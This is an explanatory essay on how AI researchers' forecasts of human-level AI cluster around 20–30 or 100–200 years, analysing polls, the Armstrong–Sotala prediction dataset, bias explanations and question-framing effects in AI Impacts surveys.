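# Forecasting how long AI problems take to solve: what estimates of 20–30 and 100–200 years rest on

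## What do estimates of 20–30 years and of 100–200 years claim?

Many published estimates of how long problems in artificial intelligence (AI) will take to solve are either 20 to 30 years or 100 to 200 years. For more than fifty years, people have asked AI researchers how long it will take to build human-level AI, a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, which many in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running catalogue by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lists 20 polls, the oldest from 1972. People ask similar questions about narrower problems, such as beating the best human players at a board game, and about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend.

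Both estimates appear in one small poll. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined to answer, and 16 answered anonymously. The two who answered by name gave the earliest and latest dates. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and director of engineering at Google, said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, said 2200.

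| Years ahead of 2018 | Dates guessed | Number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2029 | 1 |
| 18–22 | 2036, 2038, 2040 | 3 |
| 50–80 | 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two people) | 7 |
| 100–182 | 2118 (three people), 2168 (two people), 2188, 2200 | 7 |

Three guesses lie 18 to 30 years ahead, and seven lie 100 years or more ahead. Nobody picked a date between 22 and 50 years away. The mean guess is 2099, which The Verge (2018) reported as the year by which researchers guess there is a 50 percent chance of AGI. But only two of the 18 researchers named a year within a decade of 2099.

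The dates are also suspiciously round. Thirteen of the 18 are a whole number of decades from 2018, presumably because people said "fifty years" or "a hundred years" and someone added that to 2018. Three more (2040, 2080 and 2200) are round calendar years, which leaves only 2029 and 2036. Dates calculated from data would be unlikely to be round so often, and Ford himself calls the answers guesses and the survey "very informal".

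Ford picked his interviewees by prominence, and other groups answered quite differently. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) describes a larger survey in which 90 percent of the experts gave a date within the next 100 years. At most 10 percent therefore gave estimates of 100–200 years, compared with seven of Ford's 18. Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* reports a poll that the companies GoodAI and SingularityNET took at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague. Of the attendees polled, 37 percent expected human-level AI within ten years and another 28 percent thought it would take twenty, but people who travel to such a conference are probably more hopeful about it than most. Ford, speaking to The Verge, attributed his group's pessimism to age, since several of his interviewees were in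 their seventies and had lived through the field's disappointments. Readers can't check this explanation against the list because 16 of the guesses are anonymous.

The same split had appeared a year earlier in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). The engineering magazine questioned ten technologists, mainly about when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil again said 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it "could still be 20 to 50 years". Robin Hanson, author of a book on brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into software), expected it to take a century or so if emulation succeeds and two to four centuries if it does not. Brooks said well over 100 years and perhaps many hundreds. The repeated split is weaker confirmation than it seems because Kurzweil, Marcus, Brooks and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took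 part in both exercises.

### What a date can mean

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the day somebody makes it and the date it names. If they repeat the forecast later with the same date, the horizon is shorter. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* traces Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 to a 2005 book, when the date was 24 years off. It was 11 years off by 2018 and is three years off in 2026, so the forecast has left the 20–30 year range even though its date hasn't changed. Someone who says "twenty years" every decade is forecasting a later date each time.

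A date given without a probability is also ambiguous. Three surveys in the AI Impacts catalogue asked when human-level AI would arrive but did not mention probability, and the catalogue's compilers acknowledge that they do not know how participants interpreted the question. Respondents might have named the single most likely year, or the median date, by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance that human-level AI would have arrived. People who collect old predictions usually have to choose one interpretation for all of them. For example, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* assigns a single "median AI" date to each of 95 predictions, including those whose makers never mentioned a probability.

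A forecaster's median is later than their most likely year when they allow for long delays. Journalists have confused the two. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 by then, but the team kept the story centred on 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. By January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030. Several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with newer medians and reported the gap as a change of view. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects this mistake. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later.

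A probability spread is more informative than either reading because it gives the probability of the event by each of several dates. Researchers usually get one by asking respondents for three years. In polls in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption". The median answers among the most-cited AI scientists were 2024, 2050 and 2070, according to the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

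The estimate also depends a good deal on which average is used. In the results published by PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy of AI, the median 50 percent date across all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents is 2040, and the mean is 2081. The mean is later because a minority named very distant years. Counting from 2013, a writer could have reported either 27 or 68 years from the same replies.

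A small example shows how much a median leaves out. Suppose two researchers answer in 2022 and both give 2060 as their median date.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| Second researcher | 2039 | 2060 | 2119 |

The two forecasts have the same middle date, 2060, which is the only number most reports would print. The first puts as much probability into the next seven years as the second puts into the next seventeen, which matters to anyone who must decide what to prepare for in the 2020s. The first also allows for a longer wait, with a one-in-ten chance that the machine does not exist in 2288. The figures are the median answers in two surveys that AI Impacts lists, its own of 2022 and the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), with the second survey's middle date rounded up from 2059.

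The first researcher's spread contains both bands. A date 25 years off falls between the 10 and 50 percent marks, and a date 100 or 200 years off falls between the 50 and 90 percent marks. Someone with those beliefs could consistently tell one interviewer "perhaps in 25 years" and another "it may well take more than a century". Some of the disagreement between published estimates may come from people reporting different points on similar spreads. That cannot explain the disagreement in Ford's list, because he asked everybody for the same point and the answers still differed by 171 years.

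Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that each forecaster should give a wide range of dates. A forecaster who gives a narrow range would have to think that equally informed colleagues are very unlikely to see things more clearly, when they do so about half the time. Many of those colleagues give wide ranges themselves. The argument seems right, but it assumes that the colleagues' estimates are informative. If most of them are round-number guesses, combining them produces a wide range without making any date in it better supported.

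### What is supposed to be solved

The participants in the IEEE Spectrum round-up were forecasting different things, which explains part of the gap between Marcus's and Brooks's estimates. Marcus gave his 20 to 50 years for machines that read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Brooks reworded the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and allowed 50 to 100 years for machines with the intelligence and consciousness of a dog. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber answered "Soon", citing the falling price of computation, though cheaper hardware does not guarantee that anyone will know what to run on it.

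These forecasts are about at least three kinds of problem, which differ in whether anyone could tell that the problem had been solved. The clearest kind is a narrower problem with a stated criterion. For example, a match under the ordinary rules can show whether a program beats the strongest human Go player, and mathematicians or proof-checking software can check whether a proposed proof is valid. Many practical tasks have less clear criteria. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades expert forecasts on 32 specific milestones, including decoding an unknown language with the help of a Rosetta Stone-like text, and its writer admits that deciding when AI first achieved something is "hard and subjective". Still, people who disagree about whether AI has reached such a milestone know what evidence would settle the question.

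Human-level AI has no agreed test. The definitions that AI Impacts has gathered include passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's), doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and simulating every aspect of human intelligence. Later surveys define it as machines that outdo workers at every task and at lower cost. Decades could separate the first of these milestones from the last. When a poll specifies a definition, someone could in principle check whether it has been met, though checking every task would take a lot of work. Ford's question simply said "human-level AI", and each interviewee interpreted the term for themselves.

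A solution to alignment would be the hardest to test. Bostrom described the problem to IEEE Spectrum as engineering an AI that will "continue to behave as intended", even as its intelligence rises to arbitrarily high levels. Developers can test whether a present system behaves as intended in the situations they think to try, but these tests can't cover systems that do not exist yet, and Bostrom's definition includes those systems. Control of a particular system in a particular use would be testable, but that is a different and smaller problem. Neither the magazine nor Ford asked anyone when alignment would be solved. Ford says that nearly everyone he interviewed commented on alignment, but the dates on his list are for building the machine, and they don't show how long it would take to make it safe.

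### What an estimate can rest on

Epoch AI's *Literature review of TAI timelines* sorts forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) into those based on a model and those based on judgement. For the estimates discussed here, a finer division into four categories is more useful.

An unexplained judgement is an estimate given without a model, data or argument. The Prague conference ended with a round of these, mostly for fun, which Robitzski recorded. Marek Rosa, the head of GoodAI, said he had no idea which year but would say ten years if he had to. Kenneth Stanley, a researcher at Uber, estimated "between 20 and 2,000 years". Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET chose December 8, 2026, so that it would coincide with his sixtieth birthday party.

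Other forecasters list what present systems cannot do and judge how long the necessary discoveries will take. Ford's interviewees named transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned in one domain in another, and learning without human-labelled data. Even a correct list does not show when the discoveries will come. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, illustrated this with a story that The Verge repeats. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell thought it "quite futile" to estimate when such breakthroughs will come.

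An estimate from base rates starts with how often, or how fast, people solved similar problems in the past. Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and around half the answers in the AI Impacts account were between 5 and 10 percent of the way. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, matching the "two to four centuries" he gave the magazine. This assumes that the rate of progress stays constant.

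Trend extrapolation means extending a measured series until it reaches a chosen threshold. Kurzweil bases his 2029 date mostly on the growth of computing hardware. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), he told Ford that colleagues with later dates suffer from "engineer's pessimism" because they expect linear progress where he sees exponential growth. A more recent example uses the task horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it, for an AI system to complete it at a stated success rate. The forecasting model revised in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) originally used task horizon measurements from the evaluation group METR to estimate when a leading company would rather keep an AI than its human programmers.

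The range a forecast falls in appears to depend partly on its basis. Epoch AI found that models based on the inputs to AI progress gave shorter timelines than models based on past cases. One prominent input-based model gave a median of 2052. Few forecasters use only one basis, however. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's trend model to estimate when coding will be fully automated, then added about a year and a half based on his own judgement of what the model leaves out.

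## Why do so many estimates fall about twenty years ahead, and do they come with reasons?

According to an old piece of folklore, human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on the 95 dated predictions mentioned earlier. These came from 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, gathered from the literature since 1950. The rest had no usable date and were statements such as plans for building AI or claims about obstacles to it.

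Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. When someone gave a range, he took its midpoint, and when someone gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median estimate. A few people had dated something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, and he did not adjust their dates because weaker and stronger versions were about equally common. Phrases like "within fifty years" needed a judgement call because they can describe a range or a deadline. That phrase becomes 25 years if it is a range starting today, which puts it inside the suspicious window, and stays at 50 if it is a deadline.

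Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34 percent) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) that it attributes to non-experts. Both groups' predictions also closely resembled the 15 whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions, and that newer predictions might well share the errors of the old ones.

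The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failed group was bound to over-represent short-range forecasts. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1980 forecast of AI in a hundred years could not be among the 15 failures, however unfounded it was.

It can be reasonable to keep answering "twenty years". Suppose the hazard rate, the chance per year that a problem is solved given that it is still unsolved, stays at about 3.4 percent. Then the median remaining wait is always twenty years, just as a gambler waiting for a six is no closer to it after ten failed throws. But at that rate, the chance of three consecutive twenty-year periods passing without success is only one in eight, and roughly three passed between 1950 and 2012. That counts against the repeated twenty-year estimates, though it doesn't refute them.

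### How forecasters arrive at a date

Armstrong and Sotala sort the methods behind predictions into six classes. Forecasters who use a causal model work out the result from known causes, as physicists do. Those who use a non-causal model extrapolate a trend, such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Those who take the "outside view" group AI with similar cases and assume that it will follow the same course. Philosophical arguments mostly concern whether AI is possible and what stands in its way. The last two classes are expert and non-expert authority, where the reader has to trust the person who gives the date.

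The other classes require trust too. A forecaster may use Moore's law to find the year in which computers will reach a certain speed, but someone still has to judge that this speed is enough for AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest exposing such assumptions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. Robin Hanson's model, which dates the next technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones such as farming and industry, does badly on this check, because those revolutions could have come at quite different times with a different climate or less European coal. Moore's law does better, provided that a market economy survives. The check can expose a model's assumptions, but it can't produce a better date.

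How much to trust an expert's judgment depends mostly on the task. The psychologist James Shanteau listed ten conditions under which experts tend to judge well or badly. Eight of them appear below, with how each applies to human-level AI.

| Experts tend to do well when | They tend to do badly when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | They get none | Nobody can score a date until it passes |
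| The task repeats | The task is unique | Human-level AI arrives for the first time only once |
| The problem splits into parts | It does not | Forecasters can split it, but many don't |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is | Mostly subjective |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare | A few models exist, none checked against the event |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | They disagree | They disagree on what would count |
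| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | Methods and hardware keep changing |
| People expect some errors | People expect few | People do expect errors |

Only the last row is clearly favourable, as Armstrong and Sotala point out. Feedback probably matters most. A weather forecaster can make thousands of forecasts in a career and learns the next day whether each was right. A researcher who said in 1985 that AI was twenty years off had to wait until 2005 to check that forecast, too late to improve through practice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, find the same lack of feedback today. Forecasters now have track records on short-term, well-specified questions about AI, but skill on those may not carry over to a vague event decades away. *Thousands of AI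 Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal report of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, also cautions that its respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting.

Forecasters can do better by splitting the problem into smaller ones and practising on related questions that get answered. Armstrong and Sotala add that when experts perform poorly, a simple formula built from the experts' criteria often beats them. This seems like good advice in general, but researchers could only have established it on tasks with known outcomes, and nobody can yet check a formula for human-level AI this way.

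The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, were badly wrong about how hard the work would be, even though they had split the problem into parts. The 2014 paper describes their research plan as well decomposed and notes that some of them had built working computers, so they had direct experience of what was feasible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, was right about many of the difficulties, although by any reasonable standard at the time a reader should have trusted the organisers over him.

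### Steady work and new insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only labour and money, from problems that need an idea nobody has had yet. People predict fairly well how long grind will take. Video games often come out later than promised, but their predicted release dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game involves plenty of creative work. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least when they are not working on it themselves.

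It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The age of the problem suggests that a proof isn't imminent, but is no basis for predicting the year. AI may be harder to forecast in one respect, because the Riemann hypothesis is clearly stated and only the proof is missing. If AI needs new insights, nobody knows what they are. Forecasting would be easier if any one of several insights were enough, but a forecaster would need grounds for believing that.

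Many forecasts predict AI for the year in which computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This assumes that the problem needs only grind, meaning steady work without new insight. Armstrong and Sotala accept such a forecast only if it comes with a good case for that assumption, and often it doesn't. They think brain emulation is one of the few proposals with a convincing case, because it mainly requires better scanning and faster computers. In the 2014 paper they add that the distinction between grind and insight is a matter of degree.

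Researchers still disagree about whether current methods can reach human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects larger versions of current systems, with incremental improvements, to get there, and another that thinks current methods lack something basic, such as a model of how the world works. The first camp is estimating how long incremental work will take and can reasonably offer dates in the next decade. Anyone in the second camp who offers a date is estimating when someone will find the missing idea, and it's hard to see what evidence could favor twenty years over sixty.

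### A mislabelled column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for how each person reached a date, with the six methods above plus "restatement" and "unclear". In that column, 62 entries were "expert authority", which matches the paper's number of experts, and the remaining 33 match its number of non-experts. Somebody had apparently taken "expert authority" to mean "expert", as Sotala suggested, and both authors accept the correction.

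The two labels overlap only loosely. "Expert authority" seems to cover experts who gave only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An expert who offered a model or an argument therefore went into the supposedly non-expert group. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, the statistician I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec are in both groups because the dataset includes several predictions by each. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who work on AGI, are among the non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach is among the experts.

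So this comparison doesn't support the finding that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. The 2014 paper repeats that finding, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts', and presumably used the same split. The comparison doesn't show that experts predict better, either. The overall cluster doesn't depend on the split, since 34 of the 95 predictions lie in the 16–25 year window however the predictors are classified.

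Sarma and colleagues repeat the error after its correction. They quote the original claim that expert forecasts are indistinguishable from non-expert ones as evidence that AGI forecasts are hard to calibrate. Language models drafted most of their report, and the human researchers then checked every reference. But checking a quotation against its source would not reveal that its authors had since withdrawn the claim.

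### How many predictions were gut feeling?

On Grace's reading, the column shows that 62 of the 95 predictions, or 65 percent, rested on an expert's word, without a recorded model or argument. Armstrong and Sotala had the same impression from reading the collection, remarking that a surprisingly large number of forecasters did not try to break the problem into parts or build a model, and that some openly relied on their feelings. One of their two examples is an earlier manuscript by Armstrong.

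These figures don't show that 65 percent of AI researchers were guessing. Some of the 62 predictions came from non-experts passing on expert opinion, and others came from people who had reasons but didn't mention them at the time. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware. The true share of unexplained judgements could also be higher than 65 percent, because the other 33 entries include restatements and unclear cases. And the collection contains only the predictions two people could find in print, which may not reflect what researchers in general believed.

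In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 percent of the predictions that relied on expert authority fell in the 16–25 year window, compared with 39 percent of the rest, so giving reasons seems to have made little difference to the date. Grace's explanation is that the same sort of people sometimes cite their reasons and sometimes don't, more or less at random. I find no reason in the data to reject this, though the similar percentages could also mean that people choose a date first and find an argument afterwards.

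### Who predicts twenty years

Armstrong then recounted the predictions for Grace's post, using an edited version of the dataset that sorts people by what they do.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster comes mostly from AGI researchers and futurists. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away as one 10 to 25 years away, and half of their predictions were in neither range. Armstrong still sees a tendency towards 10–25 years in every group except "others", but he calls the data "incredibly sparse". The AGI researchers' percentages would fit 7 and 1 predictions out of 13. If so, two people changing their minds would change those percentages considerably. The 10–25 year window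 is also wider than the original one but holds the same 36 percent of all predictions, so the peak near twenty years looks less sharp than it did in 2012.

### Explanations for the cluster

One explanation is that twenty years is a safe answer. It is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the researcher wrong before retirement. If people reasoned this way, older researchers should predict shorter waits, since they have fewer working years left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted waiting time in the same collection. People may still pick a number that sounds safe without considering their own retirement, but that version of the explanation is very hard to test.

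The Maes-Garreau law is a less flattering version, in which people predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab compared colleagues' forecasts of when people would copy their minds into computers with the years those colleagues would turn seventy. Brooks recalled that the dates matched for each of them, but Maes didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, who named the law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), collected forecasts of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI transforms the world. Only half of them placed it before the forecaster's death, even though Kelly assumed that everyone would live to 100.

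Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied, and only 12 of those (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The near-zero correlation with age is also evidence against the law, because under it a seventy-year-old should expect AI much sooner than a thirty-year-old. Kelly's formal statement of the law is weaker and requires only that most hopeful predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime. But a forty-year-old who says "twenty years" for any reason will satisfy that, so this version can't explain why people choose that number. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for mind copying, which would save people from death more directly than human-level AI would.

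The selection explanation has better support. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date among predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who are neither AI researchers nor futurists. AGI researchers are also heavily represented in the collected predictions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 statements from them since 2000 and 16 from all other AI researchers, and estimates that selection makes collected predictions too early by something on the order of decades. It acknowledges that AGI researchers might instead know something the others don't.

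Publication also favors shorter predictions, because someone who expects AI in ten years usually has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this makes published predictions less than a decade earlier, based on a rough comparison of public statements with surveys. It also found that the original dataset included Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 but left out Mitch Kapor, who bet against him. If collectors keep only the positive answers, the dates they collect depend heavily on which years people were discussing.

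Selection and publication explain why the dates are early, but they would favour five years over twenty. Something else must explain why very early dates are rare, and the simplest candidate is that for most of this period nobody had a machine that looked five years from completion. A preference for round numbers probably explains some of the remaining clustering around twenty years. The 16–25 year window contains both 20 and 25, two of the most natural answers to a question about the fairly distant future, and most of the dates on Martin Ford's list were whole decades away. Armstrong and Sotala did not test for rounding, and their use of midpoints would make it harder to detect.

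AI Impacts regards these predictions as less reliable than many kinds of forecast but still potentially informative. The only substantial bias it can plausibly identify is a tendency to predict dates that are too early. Nobody knows how many years a reader should add to correct for it.

### Whether recent forecasts still say twenty years

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters may still be placing AI about twenty years ahead. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 24 years ahead and just inside the earlier range. They don't settle whether real progress has broken the pattern or only shifted it.

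Respondents probably don't say "twenty years" out of fixed habit, because two earlier surveys had medians at least 38 years ahead. The median was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Such a habit would have given about 2042 in 2022 and 2043 in 2023, but the median moved from 2060 to 2047 between those two years. A median of 24 years also doesn't mean that many people answered 24, since it could come from one group saying ten years and another saying sixty.

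Other forecasts have not stayed about twenty years ahead. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median for AGI fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026, though its definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. When 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed expert forecasts, the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years. It treats them as a group selected for optimism, with money to raise, but also as the people who have seen the next systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Selection may well be making their dates too early, as it did for the AGI researchers in the older collection, but those researchers typically gave a longer estimate of twenty years.

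## Do the same experts give both answers when the question changes?

People who expect AI soon often belong to different groups from people who expect it late, but that doesn't fully explain the two kinds of estimate. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, each time asking randomly chosen parts of the same sample one of two versions of its main question. One version produced dates 18 to 45 years ahead, and the other 74 to 142 years ahead.

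*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied. The 2022 survey covered the same two conferences and drew 738 replies. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

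The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details. The team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies (10 percent), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the team used to find people to invite.

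### Two questions about the same machines

One question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about the full automation of labour. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation arrives when every occupation meets this definition. In both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

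Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points, and then averaged the curves. If one person gives HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2050 and another gives it 10 percent, their average for 2050 is 50 percent. The table shows when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
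|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years ahead) | 2136 (120 years) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) | 56 years |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and the last from Portfolio. Two figures differ slightly from those AI Impacts first published (122 years for full automation in 2016 and 2059 for HLMI in 2022). No survey produced both an estimate of 20–30 years and one of 100–200 years, though the 2023 survey came close.

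### Why full automation should not come later

HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That includes every task in every job, so full automation should be feasible by the time HLMI exists. It might be feasible sooner, since people also do many tasks that belong to no occupation. Yet in every survey the date for full automation was at least 56 years later than the date for HLMI. A low response rate can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts chose at random who got which question.

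The gap would be reasonable if HLMI were defined less strictly. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person, and getting from most professions to all of them could easily take decades. Sarma and colleagues attribute this definition to the AI Impacts surveys when they cite the 69-year gap, which makes the gap look less strange than it is. Grace and colleagues started from that definition but deliberately made it more demanding. The stricter definition went with a later date, as one would expect. HLMI was 45 years ahead in the 2016 survey and 27 in the earlier one, although the two surveys also asked different people.

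Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so anyone who fears a war or a collapse might give a later date for full automation. But respondents would have to think such a disruption very likely for this to explain the whole difference. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Under AI Impacts' original method, the average curve for full automation reaches 20 percent in 2051, four years after the HLMI curve reaches 50 percent. If full automation becomes feasible as soon as HLMI arrives, respondents would have to see at least a 60 percent chance of major disruption by 2051, because a 40 percent chance of undisturbed science times a 50 percent chance of HLMI gives 20 percent.

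AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered. Based partly on that experience, the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that respondents may have misread the questions in two ways. Some may have estimated when employers will actually have replaced all workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Laws and habits could delay that for a long time, which could explain a large gap. Others may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.

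The second suggestion is less convincing. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, and then management and the arts. Manual trades should have come up more often if respondents had been thinking mainly of physical work.

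Many respondents apparently regard their own work as especially hard to automate. In 2016, those who had studied in North America as undergraduates expected machines to do every task better than people in 74 years, but gave about 124 years for automating the job of AI researcher. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. AI research is one of those tasks, so the answers conflict even for a single, mostly intellectual job. The conflict can't come only from respondents imagining some unusually difficult occupation that is automated after all the others.

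The order of the questions may matter more. Before dating full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't. This and the confusion between feasibility and adoption seem the most plausible explanations, but the two questions differ in several ways at once, so the surveys can't separate the effects. Mentioning jobs probably isn't enough to produce dates a century away, since Müller and Bostrom also asked about professions and got 27 years.

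In a third question, which didn't involve dates, AI Impacts asked respondents in 2023 how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas had covered since they started working in them. At the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in another 19 years. Robin Hanson's informal poll used nearly the same method but gave an estimate of two to four centuries. One likely reason for the difference is that Hanson asked about twenty years of progress, whereas the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, all during a period of rapid advances.

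### Asking for a year or for a probability

The answers also change when only the form of the question differs. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled forecast could describe the same probability curve in answer to either version.

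The answers differed by about a factor of two. Adamczewski reports that in 2023 the median respondent who had to name a year gave a date 20 years ahead for a 50 percent chance. Among those who had to give a probability, the median answer was only 30 percent for 20 years ahead and reached 50 percent at 40 years. After AI Impacts fitted and averaged the curves, the 50 percent dates were 17 and 34 years ahead, respectively. The published figure of 24 years combines the results from the two halves of the sample.

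The same thing happened with a much more concrete event, machines becoming able to do a retail salesperson's job. Only about 15 percent of the people who named a year said the chance would reach 50 percent in 2043 or later. But among those who gave a probability for 2043, the median was 50 percent.

Grace and colleagues found this effect in all their prediction questions in 2016, and psychologists had described it before them. Nobody knows which form of question gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to avoid an arbitrary choice, but the date still depends on the mix of question forms. If AI Impacts had asked only for years, as Müller and Bostrom did, its 2023 result would have been 2040.

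The effect may arise because people spread their answers over whatever scale the question offers. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years in one group and 10, 30 and 50 percent in the other. These are round numbers, like most of the dates on Martin Ford's list, and they don't seem to come from a forecast that people already had in mind.

### Averaging a divided group

Because AI Impacts averages the respondents' curves, its 50 percent date may be one that few respondents would give. This matters most for full automation. When Adamczewski looked at the probabilities people's curves implied for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. The published date of 2116 is roughly a balance between these two groups, much like the mean of Ford's list. The group that thinks full automation is very remote also keeps the average low for centuries, so under the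 original method the combined curve doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

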